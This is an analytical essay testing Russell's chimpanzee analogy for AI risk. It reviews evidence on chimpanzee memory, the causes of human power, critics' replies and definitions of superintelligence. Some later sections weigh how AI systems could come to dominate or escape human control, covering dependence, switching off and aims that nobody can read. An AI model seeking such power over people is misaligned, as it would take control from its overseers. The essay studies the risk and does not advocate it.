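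Matsuzawa was not persuaded by the practice studies. WKNO FM (2014) recounts his reaction, as he described it to the science writer Virginia Morell. He held up a journal containing one of the studies and said that he could not believe it. Chimpanzees, he said, are better than humans at "one thing — one thing", and he didn't understand why people need to be "superior in all domains". Live Science's *Chimps Have Better Short-term Memory Than Humans* reports that he showed the video to an audience of scientists and journalists and told them that "nobody can do it", except for a few people with savant syndrome. Science News Explores' *Chimp's gift for numbers* likewise says that, as of 2012, no human competitor had ever been faster or more accurate than Ayumu.

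This reply can't be right about accuracy with five numerals unless the retests are flawed, but it may be right about speed. Silberberg and Kearns claim in their abstract that their two people matched Ayumu's accuracy, and they don't mention how quickly the two responded. Responding quickly helps in a memory test because the player has less time to forget. But response speed also depends on dexterity and on how much the player wants a food reward, so it is poor evidence about memory.

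### More than five numerals

Matsuzawa's best evidence comes from a later paper, published in 2009 and cited by Roberts and Quillinan. He reported that chimpanzees got 80 percent of trials right with eight numerals shown for 210 milliseconds. Eight numerals have 40,320 possible orders. On the same assumptions as before, a player would need to remember between six and seven numerals on an average trial to score that well. If trained people can do no better than Ayumu with five numerals but can't manage eight, he would still have a real advantage.

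Roberts and Quillinan tried to find people who could match him by putting a version of the task online as a game and recruiting players through blogs and Twitter. In one month, about 170 people played roughly 16,500 trials. The median player did 24 trials and the most active did 3,382. Players could start with a single symbol and work up, or go straight to nine numerals shown for 210 milliseconds.

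| Numerals shown for about 210 ms | Chimpanzees | People |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ayumu about 79%; Ai below the students | Students about 38%; people with practice level with Ayumu or above him |
| 6 | No score in these studies | Best online player 80% (5 trials) |
| 7 | No score in these studies | The same player 60% (5 trials) |
| 8 | 80% in Matsuzawa's report | No separate score from the online game |
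| 9 | No score in the 2007 paper | All online attempts 3% (75 of 2,347); best player 18% (174 trials) |

So Roberts and Quillinan tested people with fewer than eight numerals and with more, but published no score for eight. The nine-numeral figures suggest that an ordinary player would do badly at eight. They don't show what someone with Cook and Wilson's training could do, because the best player at nine numerals had made only 174 attempts. In Roberts and Quillinan's regression on the online results, practice significantly predicted success. Each thousand extra trials went with an increase of about 11 percentage points in the share of numerals a player got right. Part of this association must come from good players choosing to play for longer, but it would still be rash to take 18 percent as the human limit.

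The online game was also easier than the Kyoto task because it always used consecutive numerals starting from 1. A player who had seen where 1, 2, 3 and 5 were could work out that the remaining square hid the 4, whereas the Kyoto set could have gaps. Roberts and Quillinan found that 66 players scored on average within 5 percentage points of Ayumu with five numerals, but they had selected these players for getting more than 75 percent of their five-numeral trials right. A group selected this way was almost bound to average about 80 percent, and because most players did so few trials, some of them were probably just lucky.

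According to their abstract, the 2007 paper showed that chimpanzees can remember nine numerals after 210 milliseconds, but this combines two experiments. The paper tested nine numerals in the masking task, which has no time limit, and the 210-millisecond figure comes from a different task. When Matsuzawa told his audience that six out of six chimpanzees could rapidly remember nine digits, he may also have meant the masking task, since all six had mastered it.

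Roberts and Quillinan conclude that people can do better than the 2007 paper suggested, but not as well as chimpanzees. The practice studies contradict the second claim for five numerals. It could be true for eight, but the evidence comes from one chimpanzee with years of experience and from people who mostly played for a few minutes.

### Remembering where the digits were

Russell's example of the chimpanzees' advantage is recalling sequences of digits. Most people would take that to mean something like hearing 7, 2, 9, 4, 1 and repeating it, which requires remembering an arbitrary order. In the Kyoto task, the numerals all appear at once and the order is always lowest to highest. The player has to remember where each numeral was. A player who planned a path across the screen and then forgot the numerals would still get the trial right by following that path.

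Neuroanthropology's *Chimps with Photographic Memories* (2008) describes a contest on British television in which Ayumu easily beat Ben Pridmore, then second in the world rankings for competitive memory, using five numerals. Pridmore can memorize a shuffled deck of cards in 30 seconds and regularly memorizes numbers up to 400 digits long. A television contest is weak evidence, and Pridmore may have had little practice at the task. Still, if the Kyoto task measured recall of digit sequences, someone who can recall 400 digits should not lose with only five. No chimpanzee in the Kyoto experiments had to repeat an arbitrary sequence.

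The difference between Ayumu and the students may not even have been one of memory. When the students had 650 milliseconds to look, they were as accurate as he was, even though he responded faster and they therefore had to remember the positions for longer. They did worse than him only when the display was too short for them to look around the screen. This suggests that Ayumu took in the numerals more quickly but stored them about as well as the students did. Sally Boysen, a psychologist at Ohio State University, told Science News Explores in 2007 that chimpanzees "may have a perceptual advantage". Roberts and Quillinan cite eye-tracking research in which chimpanzees made shorter fixations than people, and more of them per second, which would help anybody scanning a screen. They also found that people did worse when the numerals were further apart, and that this mattered more than the display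 time, as one would expect if people were trying to look at the numerals one by one.

When nine numerals appeared for 210 milliseconds, players in Roberts and Quillinan's study chose the first numeral correctly about 80 percent of the time but did worse with each later one. Roberts and Quillinan take this to mean that people can identify the numerals in that time but soon forget where each one was. The same pattern would appear if people had time to see only a few of the nine, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

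Matsuzawa suggests another explanation for the human scores, which is that people can't help attaching meanings to numerals, and these associations take up room in memory. If so, people should do better with symbols that mean nothing to them. Roberts and Quillinan tested this with arrows, colours, letters and invented symbols, and people got about 10 percent fewer right than with numerals. The unfamiliar symbols may have been harder to tell apart, so this is only moderate evidence against his explanation. The Cambridge psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks Ayumu may see numerals as colours and remember the sequence of colours after the numerals vanish. That would make Ayumu unusual, and researchers couldn't use him to compare the two species.

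Gizmodo's *This chimp will kick your ass at memory games* reports that Matsuzawa and his colleagues also propose an evolutionary explanation: the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees may have had a memory like Ayumu's, which humans lost as their brains took on new functions. This *trade-off hypothesis* resembles Kelly's rule that no designer can optimize everything at once. It depends on people having lost the ability, but two American students recovered it, or something that gave the same results, through practice. Ai didn't show the ability either, even though she has a chimpanzee's brain.

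### Estimates of chimpanzee working memory

Inoue and Matsuzawa called this working memory, but the Kyoto task is a doubtful test of working memory in the strict sense. The player memorizes one array and recalls it, without having to update it with new information in the meantime. Russell cites their paper but uses the term "short-term memory", which fits the task better.

Researchers who have looked for working memory in the stricter sense disagree about how much chimpanzees have. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews the experiments that measure it and concludes that a chimpanzee can hold 2 ± 1 items, against the 7 ± 2 that George Miller gave for humans. Each figure gives the range expected in practice, not an average with a margin of error, so a typical chimpanzee would hold one to three items and a typical human adult five to nine.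 The review also compares how well the species set goals and subgoals, and how well they keep their attention on what matters while ignoring distractions. It concludes that chimpanzees perform about as well as children of four or five in every respect.

Read first proposed the figure of 2 ± 1 in 2008, and he inferred it from how well different chimpanzees crack nuts, not from a memory test. Cracking a nut with stones means coordinating the nut, a hammer and an anvil, which seems to require keeping three things in mind. Matsuzawa writes in *Primate Memory*, an essay in *Inference*, that young chimpanzees only start to manage it at around four or five. But an animal might fail at nut-cracking because it is too weak or clumsy, or because it hasn't watched its mother for long enough. The experiments that the 2022 review adds are therefore more important than Read's original inference.

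Ayumu's scores appear too high for a working memory of 2 ± 1. By the rough calculation above, 79 percent with five numerals requires more than three remembered positions on an average trial, and 80 percent with eight numerals requires more than six. Either the range is too low, at least for Ayumu, or the task doesn't measure what Read and colleagues mean by working memory. According to Collins, Read and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves. That possibility would make sense if Ayumu retains something like a brief picture of the whole screen, because he wouldn't have to remember each numeral separately. Inoue and Matsuzawa suggested this when they compared his performance with *eidetic imagery*, the ability of some children to keep a detailed image of a scene after it has gone.

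The psychologist Christoph Völter and colleagues reached a much higher estimate in 2019 with a task that needs no numerals. They hid food in several boxes and let a chimpanzee choose one at a time. Science Focus' *Chimps' working memory "similar to seven-year-old children"* reports that the boxes went out of sight for 15 seconds after each choice. To get all the food, the chimpanzee had to remember which boxes it had already emptied and update that list after each choice. The Conversation's account of the study, *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, distinguishes the task from tests of short-term memory because it requires this updating. The researchers added boxes as the animals improved. In one version the boxes looked identical, so the chimpanzees had to remember their positions, and in another the researchers shuffled different-looking boxes between searches.

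The best chimpanzees remembered at least four items, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. Like people, they did worse when they had to do a similar task at the same time, which suggests that both tasks drew on the same limited resource. According to SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, Völter compares the chimpanzees to seven-year-old children and says his task "does not rely on extensive training".

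One chimpanzee's score above seven is hard to reconcile with an upper limit of three. To defend the lower estimate, one would have to argue that this animal used a strategy that reduced how much it had to remember, such as working along the row from one end. Shuffling the boxes was a good way to prevent that strategy. But the score comes from a single young animal, and as with Ayumu, we can't tell how typical it is. I would put more weight on the finding that several animals managed four items, which is still above Read's range.

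The disagreement is less important for Russell's purposes than it looks. Read and colleagues put chimpanzees at the level of a four- or five-year-old child and Völter at that of a seven-year-old, so neither comparison favours chimpanzees over human adults. The case for a chimpanzee advantage comes entirely from very few animals in the numeral tests.

### Newer tests

The best experiment would give several young chimpanzees and several people the same amount of practice, then test them with five to nine numerals at 210 milliseconds. The most recent large study from Kyoto had suitable chimpanzees but didn't make this comparison. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) taught the same three mothers and their children to order numerals up to 19 between April 2011 and November 2014. Ai and Ayumu came to the test booth on 630 days. At four to six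 sessions of 50 trials a day, each would have done between 126,000 and 189,000 trials. Pal, one of the other young chimpanzees, learned to order two-digit numerals with 100 percent accuracy.

The chimpanzees performed worse when white squares covered the numerals, and their performance also depended on how many numerals were on screen. So even very experienced chimpanzees find the task harder when they have to remember. In 2015, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa tested six people aged 24 to 29 on the same equipment, but gave them only the version that didn't require memory, and deliberately didn't train them. The study therefore compares how the two species read two-digit numerals, but doesn't show which remembers digits better.

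Roberts and Quillinan set up an improved version of their game for visitors to Edinburgh Zoo. It draws numerals at random from one to nine, as in Kyoto, runs on a single machine with accurate timing, and records each player's age. Age could matter because every comparison so far has been between a young chimpanzee and human adults. Roberts and Quillinan cite research in which 2 to 15 percent of children aged six to ten could describe a detailed picture after it was removed as though they were still looking at it, an ability that fades by adulthood. If young humans turned out to do as well as young chimpanzees, Ayumu's lead over the students would reflect his age much more than his species.

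### What the argument loses without the chimpanzees' memory

The practice studies had been in print for almost a decade when Russell wrote "probably", so his hedge was reasonable only if he didn't know about them. One well-practised young chimpanzee remembered the positions of five briefly displayed numerals better than unpractised adults did, but a few people equalled or beat him after practice. Nobody has properly compared the two species with eight numerals. This evidence isn't enough to show that chimpanzees have better short-term memory than humans.

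The evidence does not weaken version A of the argument. Version C needs only the concession that some human abilities are no better than a chimpanzee's, and would be slightly simpler without that concession. The evidence does weaken version B, though even that depends on what we are comparing.

Version B still holds if we compare individuals. An ability profile lists what an agent can do now, not what it could do after two months of practice. In 2007 Ayumu was better at the limited-hold task than any of the nine students, even if practice explains why. Yet he lived in an enclosure where human staff arranged his meals and his working day, and his score gave him no more control over either than his mother had. So people who were worse than Ayumu on one cognitive dimension still had power over him. They could have trained at the task, but they had this power without doing so.

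Version B is harder to defend if we compare the two species at their best. With five numerals, Cook and Wilson's students did better than Ayumu, the best chimpanzee on record. Matsuzawa's report about eight numerals might restore the chimpanzees' lead, but it is weak evidence. Someone who believes the necessity claim could then say that chimpanzees have not been shown to match us at anything, and that this is why we are in charge.

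Russell would also lose some of the example's force, because chimpanzees are our close relatives and the test used digits, a human invention. Losing to an ape at ordering numerals is more surprising than losing to a bat at hearing echoes, although either would refute the necessity claim. People who remember the video are likely to be more impressed by it than the evidence warrants, as Collins was at first. He wrote the post *Chimps 1, Humans 0* in 2012 after seeing the videos at the start of a talk by the economist Colin Camerer, and later published a correction.

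### Other animals that could take the chimpanzees' place

An experiment from the same institute, published in 2014, might be a better example. Christopher Martin, Camerer, Matsuzawa and colleagues had chimpanzees play simple competitive games against each other on touch screens. Each player chose left or right. One won a reward if the two choices matched, and the other won if they differed.

Suppose the player who wants a match gets three pieces of apple for matching on the left but only one for matching on the right, while the opponent gets two pieces for any mismatch. If the matcher always chose left, the opponent would notice and always choose right. Game theory predicts that each player will mix the two choices so that the other gains nothing by favouring either side. If the opponent chooses left with probability q, the matcher expects 3q pieces from left and 1 − q from right. These are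 equal when q is one quarter, so the opponent should choose left a quarter of the time. The matcher should choose left half the time, despite the bigger reward there, because the opponent gets two pieces for a mismatch whichever side they choose. An *equilibrium* is a pair of mixtures where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

In three games of this kind the chimpanzees' choices were very close to the equilibrium, and closer than those of two groups of people who played under similar conditions without being told their opponents' rewards. Outguessing a competitor seems more relevant to power than remembering where a numeral was, but this experiment has some of the same problems as the memory test. It again used few animals, and they had spent years working at touch screens for food. The chimpanzees also played other chimpanzees, so the experiment doesn't show that they would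 beat people. A player at the equilibrium can't be exploited but also doesn't exploit a careless opponent, which a person who departs from the equilibrium may be trying to do.

Pigeons have done better than students on the Monty Hall problem. In this problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers a switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times in three, since the first choice is wrong two times in three, but most people think it makes no difference. In a study published in 2010, Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder gave pigeons a version with three lighted keys and grain as the prize. The birds switched on about a third of trials at first and about 96 percent after a month. Students who played 200 trials ended up switching only about two-thirds of the time.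 Switching at the pigeons' final rate wins about 65 percent of trials, compared with about 56 percent at the students' rate.

This is a real human weakness on a problem that people invented, but it is a weakness at learning the answer by trial and error. Someone who has heard the explanation will switch every time. The pigeons are "ahead on a cognitive dimension" only if we count learning from rewards separately from learning by being told. I think we should, since people here are poor at the first and good at the second, but a critic could disagree.

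Food-storing birds are the hardest example to dismiss. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow that lives in the mountains of western North America, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn in several thousand places and finds many of them again months later, sometimes under snow. Biologists have studied its memory far more closely than that of the squirrel in Kelly's essay. No one has tested people on the same task, so it is a guess that the bird would do better. That guess is much safer than the one about chimpanzees, because a few weeks of practice would probably not let a student remember several thousand unmarked holes in a mountainside until spring. The nutcracker uses long-term memory, so to use this example Russell would have to change "short-term" to "long-term" as well as replace the chimpanzee.

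## Checking the cause: why humans have power over chimpanzees

Russell's other factual claim is that chimpanzees survive "only because we deign to allow it". This is much better supported than the claim about memory, although "allow" suggests a decision that nobody has made. How humans gained this power is less clear. Much of the evidence points to knowledge that people built up over many generations, and less of it to individual intelligence. This evidence is a problem for version C, the analogy between chimpanzees' situation and our future, but not for version B, the counterexample, which it may even support.

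### How chimpanzees are doing

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard list of threatened species, classes the chimpanzee as Endangered. In the assessment behind this listing, *Pan troglodytes, Chimpanzee* (2016), Humle, Maisels and colleagues suspect that numbers will fall by more than half between 1975 and 2050, or three chimpanzee generations. The western subspecies is Critically Endangered, one category worse. Its population fell by more than 80 percent in about 25 years and its range shrank by a fifth, according to Mongabay's *Western chimpanzee numbers declined by more than 80 percent over the past quarter century* (2017). In April 2026, *A new southern limit for the distribution of African great apes* still listed the central subspecies as Endangered.

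Population figures are rough, because surveyors estimate them from the nests that chimpanzees build each night. The 2003 estimate for the whole species was 172,700 to 299,700. The newer figures that Humle and colleagues give for the four subspecies add up to roughly 345,000 to 470,000. These include a large population in the north of the Democratic Republic of Congo, outside the previously known range, so the higher total doesn't mean that chimpanzees are recovering. The review *Human-Borne Pathogens* says that there were about a million chimpanzees at the start of the twentieth century and 172,000 to 300,000 today, but the second figure appears to be the 2003 estimate. If the million is right, the newer total puts the loss since 1900 at between a half and two-thirds.

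Poaching is the greatest threat to most chimpanzees, even though killing them is illegal in every country where they live. Hunters usually shoot them after coming across them by chance, and many die in wire snares set for other animals. Farmers kill some for raiding crops. West Africa had lost more than 80 percent of its original forest by the early 2000s, and in Central Africa logging roads let hunters reach places they couldn't before. Females give birth only once every five or six years, so a community can't quickly replace its dead. People also pass on diseases, and Ryan and Walsh (2011), in *Consequences of Non-Intervention for Infectious Disease in African Great Apes*, list respiratory infections caught from humans among the confirmed causes of death in wild apes.

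Hardly anyone who harms chimpanzees wants there to be fewer of them. Even poachers want meat or money, and would presumably be happy if chimpanzees were more common. Mining is the clearest case. *Threat of mining to African great apes* (2024) estimates that up to a third of Africa's great apes face risks from industrial mining projects, and part of the demand for the minerals comes from clean energy, which people want for good reasons. So one species can ruin another without hating it or thinking about it much, if both need the same land and only one can clear it.

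Russell's phrase nevertheless overstates how much control humans have. The Ebola virus has reached about 14 percent of the central chimpanzee's range since the early 1990s, and conservationists have not been able to keep it out. At Gombe in Tanzania, where Jane Goodall began her research in 1960, the population has dropped from about 150 to 77. eTurboNews' *Tanzania’s Iconic Gombe Chimpanzees Plunge Nearly 50 Percent Since Jane Goodall’s Era* reports that disease accounts for more than half of the recorded deaths there and fights between chimpanzee communities for about a fifth. Humans could certainly exterminate chimpanzees if they tried, but saving them is harder, and no single body decides whether to do it. Versions A and B, though, require only that humans endanger chimpanzees, which they plainly do.

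### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The obvious explanation is that humans are cleverer. In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues published the best-known attempt to find out in what way. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and a smaller group of orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as watching someone open a tube and then trying to open one, following a person's gaze or using a pointing finger to find food.

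The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tests, but on the social tests the children were right about three-quarters of the time, roughly twice as often as the chimpanzees. A toddler's brain is already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, so if brain size alone explained human superiority, the children should have done better on both kinds of test.

The social half of the comparison may have favored the children, because the experimenters were human and the apes had to read another species' gestures. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the gap, since many of the apes had spent years around human keepers, but it could have widened it.

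It is also odd to use two-year-olds to explain what adults can do. A 2014 study by Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues compared children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children were level with the apes on physical tests and ahead on social ones. By four, they were ahead on both and their social lead had grown, while the apes' scores on the physical tests had barely changed.

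One reading is that children are born better at learning from other people, and that this is how they become better at everything else. The order of events fits this reading, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that human reasoning about objects matures slowly, as most things do in human childhood, and would have overtaken the apes' even without this advantage in learning from others. The studies also can't separate inheritance from upbringing, because people had already been talking to every child in them for two years.

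### Knowledge that outlives the people who found it

Being good at learning from others lets people improve techniques over generations, an effect that no test of individuals can measure. If a child can copy a technique reliably, it survives its inventor's death. Someone in the next generation may improve it slightly, and the generation after that starts from the improved version. Anthropologists call this *cumulative culture*. Language speeds it up because people can describe a technique to someone who has never seen it, and writing lets people learn from teachers who have died.

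Chimpanzees have traditions too. Some communities crack nuts with stones and others fish for termites, and the young learn by watching. But their techniques seem to improve little, if at all, from one generation to the next, whereas people started with stone hammers and eventually built steam-powered ones.

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains human success mainly by cumulative culture. A commenter in the forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarizes some of his evidence. Well-educated European explorers repeatedly died in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers didn't know how to find or prepare the food. Some small groups lost complicated technologies, such as boats, after becoming isolated. The commenter adds that he doesn't know how to make bronze, despite having a physics degree. Henrich also describes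 a feedback loop. Cooking and grinding made food easier to digest, which allowed humans to have smaller guts and larger brains. Larger brains then allowed them to learn more techniques, including better ways to prepare food.

If this is right, comparing the abilities of one human and one chimpanzee leaves out most of what gives humans their power. A person without tools, alone in a forest with an adult chimpanzee, would be in serious danger. The people who endanger chimpanzees have rifles, chainsaws and mining companies, and no single person could have invented any of these from scratch. The numerals on Ayumu's screen also took many generations to develop.

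### The case against the analogy

David Chapman, who wrote *Better without AI*, uses this history against the first premise of version C of the argument from chimpanzees, that humans have power over chimpanzees mainly because of their cognitive abilities. In a passage quoted in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, he says that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". Empowering technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and he attributes this to cultural evolution, not to any increase in innate intelligence. A rough timeline in the same discussion puts the origin of our species at 200,000 years ago, farming at 12,000, the first known city at 9,000 and writing at perhaps 5,000. On those dates, humans spent 94 percent of their existence without farms. If their brains stayed much the same while their power grew enormously,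 brains can't explain the growth.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI: A Deceptive Analogy* (2020), Magnus Vinding disputes the second premise, that AI systems may be as far ahead of humans as humans are ahead of chimpanzees. He thinks the two most important differences are that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have symbolic language, with which they can build up a science, and technology that each generation improves. He calls both "zero-to-one" differences and argues that nobody can repeat them, because a species can only go from nothing to something once. In his view, an AI might improve our physics, but it can't create physics from nothing as humans did.

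It follows, he thinks, that people will not be as baffled by advanced AI as chimpanzees are by us. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People are capable of it and have whole sciences devoted to minds, so they can understand a good deal about minds much abler than their own. (Vinding also repeats the claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, but nothing in his argument depends on it.)

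Vinding's other argument is about how far ability can rise above the human level. People who worry about AI sometimes picture a scale on which the village idiot and Einstein are close together and a superintelligence is far above both. He checks this picture against chess, using Elo ratings. A beginner starts at around 300, the highest rating any human has reached is 2882, and estimates of perfect play come to around 3600. The champion is therefore about 2,500 points above a beginner but only about 700 below perfect play. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion, which also suggests that the human range is wide.

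This is a good argument against the picture, but a gap that looks small next to the whole human range can still mean that the champion loses almost every game. In the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent should expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game. For a deficit of 700, that is about 0.017, or fewer than two points in a hundred games. Chess also has a ceiling because its rules are fixed, and nobody knows where the ceiling is for running a company or designing a virus.

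The person who began the forum discussion raises a third problem: humans and chimpanzees are only one example of a big lead in ability bringing power. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees do not control the forest. The smartest animal in a place does not seem to control it as a general rule. Davis's example of the elephant and the mouse illustrates the same point. The poster suspects that humans crossed some threshold, and that an AI might or might not cross another one.

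John Maynard Smith and George Price used a model from game theory, the Hawk-Dove game, to explain why animals often avoid serious fights. Two animals want the same prize, and a hawk fights for it while a dove gives way. If losing a fight does more harm than the prize is worth, the proportion of hawks in the population settles at the value of the prize divided by the harm. With a prize worth 2 and an injury of 10, one animal in five is a hawk. When too many others are aggressive, an animal does worse by being aggressive too, however clever it is. In a game of chicken, a driver can even beat a smarter opponent by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. But all of this assumes that each side can hurt the other, and chimpanzees as a group can do almost nothing to humanity. People could do a lot to an AI system as long as they can switch it off, and this important difference between the two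 cases weakens version C.

### What the critics leave out

Chapman is right that culture explains the change from spears to satellites, but brains may still have mattered a great deal, since a cause can be necessary even if it was present long before its effect. Human children pick up language from whoever is around. The chimpanzees Ai and Ayumu had years of patient teaching at the Primate Research Institute and learned to put numerals in order, an impressive achievement for a chimpanzee but roughly where a child begins arithmetic.

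Read and colleagues go further, arguing that larger working memory made complex human technology and societies possible. A person making a hand-axe has to picture the finished tool inside a block of stone and keep that goal in mind through a series of smaller steps, which great apes seem unable to do. They report that stone tools became more complex during the period when they think working memory expanded in human ancestors. This evidence is indirect, since nobody can test the memory of an extinct species. If they are right, Russell picked an unfortunate example, because working memory would be one of the causes of human power and, by their estimate, chimpanzees have less of it.

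Chapman's history also understates how powerful early humans were compared with chimpanzees. A commenter on the forum points out that anatomically modern humans already depended on cooking and grinding their food, which they had to learn from each other, so their development differed from that of chimpanzees from the start. People had also reached Australia and the Americas before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees still live in only one belt of Africa. "Not more powerful" may be about right for the very first humans, but not for most of the 200,000 years.

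Vinding's zero-to-one argument has a different weakness, which is that large gaps in power don't require a zero-to-one step. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). If someone had taken the design of a modern air conditioner back to 1517, nobody could have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas is related to its temperature. But the people of 1517 had language, mathematics and printed books, so they were already on our side of Vinding's step. Between about 1880 and 1914, European states, which had better guns, took control of almost all of Africa, even though both sides had the same kind of brain and the same capacity for culture.

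Vinding could answer that people in 1517 lacked modern physics, which we have. That leaves less room for surprise, but someone better than us at using the physics we know might still build things we don't expect. Physicists have known the equations that govern molecules since the 1920s, but nobody could reliably predict the shapes of most proteins until 2020.

Yudkowsky was replying to François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, who had argued that intelligence belongs to civilization more than to any brain. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," Chollet wrote, and he expected a superhuman AI to be similarly limited by its surroundings. Yudkowsky answered that an AI wouldn't have to grow up in the jungle. Human knowledge is stored in a form that a program can read, whereas every human baby has to learn it from scratch. The Go program AlphaGo began with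 a large collection of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and passed the best human players after three days of playing against itself.

AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than he suggests. Go has simple rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from every one. Politics and medicine have no comparable simulator. Access to the human record doesn't by itself put AI ahead of humans, since humans wrote it and can read it too. A commenter in the forum discussion doubts that anyone could have got much out of a language model in 1950, even with the code and the computers, because there was no internet to train it on. AI could get ahead by passing on knowledge faster once it has it. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while copying a program takes a few minutes. If one copy learns something useful, the others might have it the same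 day.

The person who started the forum discussion isn't sure that would be enough to repeat the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He thinks AI could be much better than people at accumulating knowledge, but that the difference between doing it and not doing it may matter more than the difference between doing it well and doing it very well. The disagreement seems to be about this point. Comparing humans with chimpanzees can't settle it, because chimpanzees don't accumulate knowledge, so the comparison gives no evidence about the effect of doing it better.

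Version C can still work with revised premises. The first would be that humans gained power because they could accumulate knowledge and other apes mostly couldn't. The second would be that AI systems may accumulate knowledge much faster than humans do. This argument is more accurate than one based on big brains. It also seems less frightening at first, because even a fast-learning AI would have to learn some things before it became dangerous.

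The critics' account of history supports version B, which targets the necessity claim. If humans got their power largely from inherited knowledge and tools, then individual cognitive superiority mattered even less than Russell assumed. An AI with mediocre reasoning but excellent access to other people's discoveries might be dangerous, just as a mediocre man with a rifle is dangerous to a chimpanzee.

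### Makers, dependents and a warning

People decide how to build and train AI systems, whereas chimpanzees had no part in designing humans. Carlsmith gives this as one of his reasons for calling the analogy far from airtight. This difference weakens version C, especially the step from a powerful AI to a harmful one, because developers can try to give a system aims that suit people and test it in thousands of situations before release. How much protection this gives depends on how well training works. The forum discussion describes current systems as huge collections of numbers that nobody can read in any useful sense, so their makers may not know what aims they have produced.

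AI also depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) treats this dependence as decisive. It argues that minds can't exist without bodies, and that there is no evidence that anything except eons of evolution can produce a body that sustains itself, so an AI that wiped out humanity would soon break down. Yudkowsky answers that a system able to design proteins to order might build whatever biological machinery it needed. That is possible in principle, but nobody has seen such a system.

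Even without such a machine, dependence gives only limited protection. Humans depend on cattle and have complete power over them. Needing someone is a reason to keep them alive, and perhaps to treat them decently, but it doesn't put them in charge. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, makes a related point about governments in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers, and that this could change once AI can do both jobs. Chimpanzees never had this protection, because humans never depended on them. So, while the dependence lasts, this difference is a reason to doubt the version of C that ends in extinction, but a much weaker reason to doubt the version that ends in a loss of control.

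Finally, chimpanzees could not have foreseen the danger of the first farm, let alone agreed to stop it. People have been writing about the risks of AI for decades, and can pass laws about it. This also weakens version C, because a lead in ability is less likely to turn into power over someone who is expecting it. But foresight helps only if people act on it, and efforts to protect chimpanzees are a discouraging example. Every government in their range forbids killing them, but poaching continues because enforcement is weak and the meat sells. Mongabay's *10-year plan hopes to give western chimpanzees a fighting chance* (2020) describes nine strategies that the IUCN set out for the western subspecies up to 2030, including better legal protection and more attention to chimpanzees when governments plan land use. With AI, the people making the rules would at least be protecting themselves rather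 than another species.

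## Deciding what "superintelligent" means when abilities are uneven

Version C of the argument, the analogy, supposes that AI systems may get as far ahead of people as people are ahead of chimpanzees. Most writers would call such a system superintelligent, but they disagree about how many abilities it has to be ahead in. The British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 definition required all of them. Later definitions require nearly all, most, or "a broad range", and the definition in an executive order that Donald Trump signed in September 2026 covers even a spam filter. A system with uneven abilities can meet one of these definitions and fail another, so we can't judge how dangerous it is from whether someone calls it superintelligent.

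### Good, Bostrom and the 2025 Statement

Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. This argument relies only on the machine's ability to design machines. A machine that was superb at that but bad at poetry could set off the same explosion, if such a thing is possible, so Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires.

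*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also quotes a slightly looser definition than Good's, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, and "of interest" lets a reader ignore failures that nobody cares about. Bostrom also describes a "strong superintelligence", which vastly exceeds the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity. That is a much higher standard, because a machine could outdo every individual scientist and still achieve less than all of them working together.

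In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its context paragraph says that many leading AI companies aim to build systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence less strictly, as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) uses "vastly more capable than humans" and doesn't mention tasks. An AI that outperformed all humans at 51 out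 of 100 cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition but could hardly meet the description in the statement, so people who supported the ban may have had quite different machines in mind.

Russell had called superiority in all relevant dimensions a "rather strong assumption", but signing the Statement did not contradict this. The context paragraph describes what companies want to build, and Russell never said that only a system superior in all those dimensions would be dangerous.

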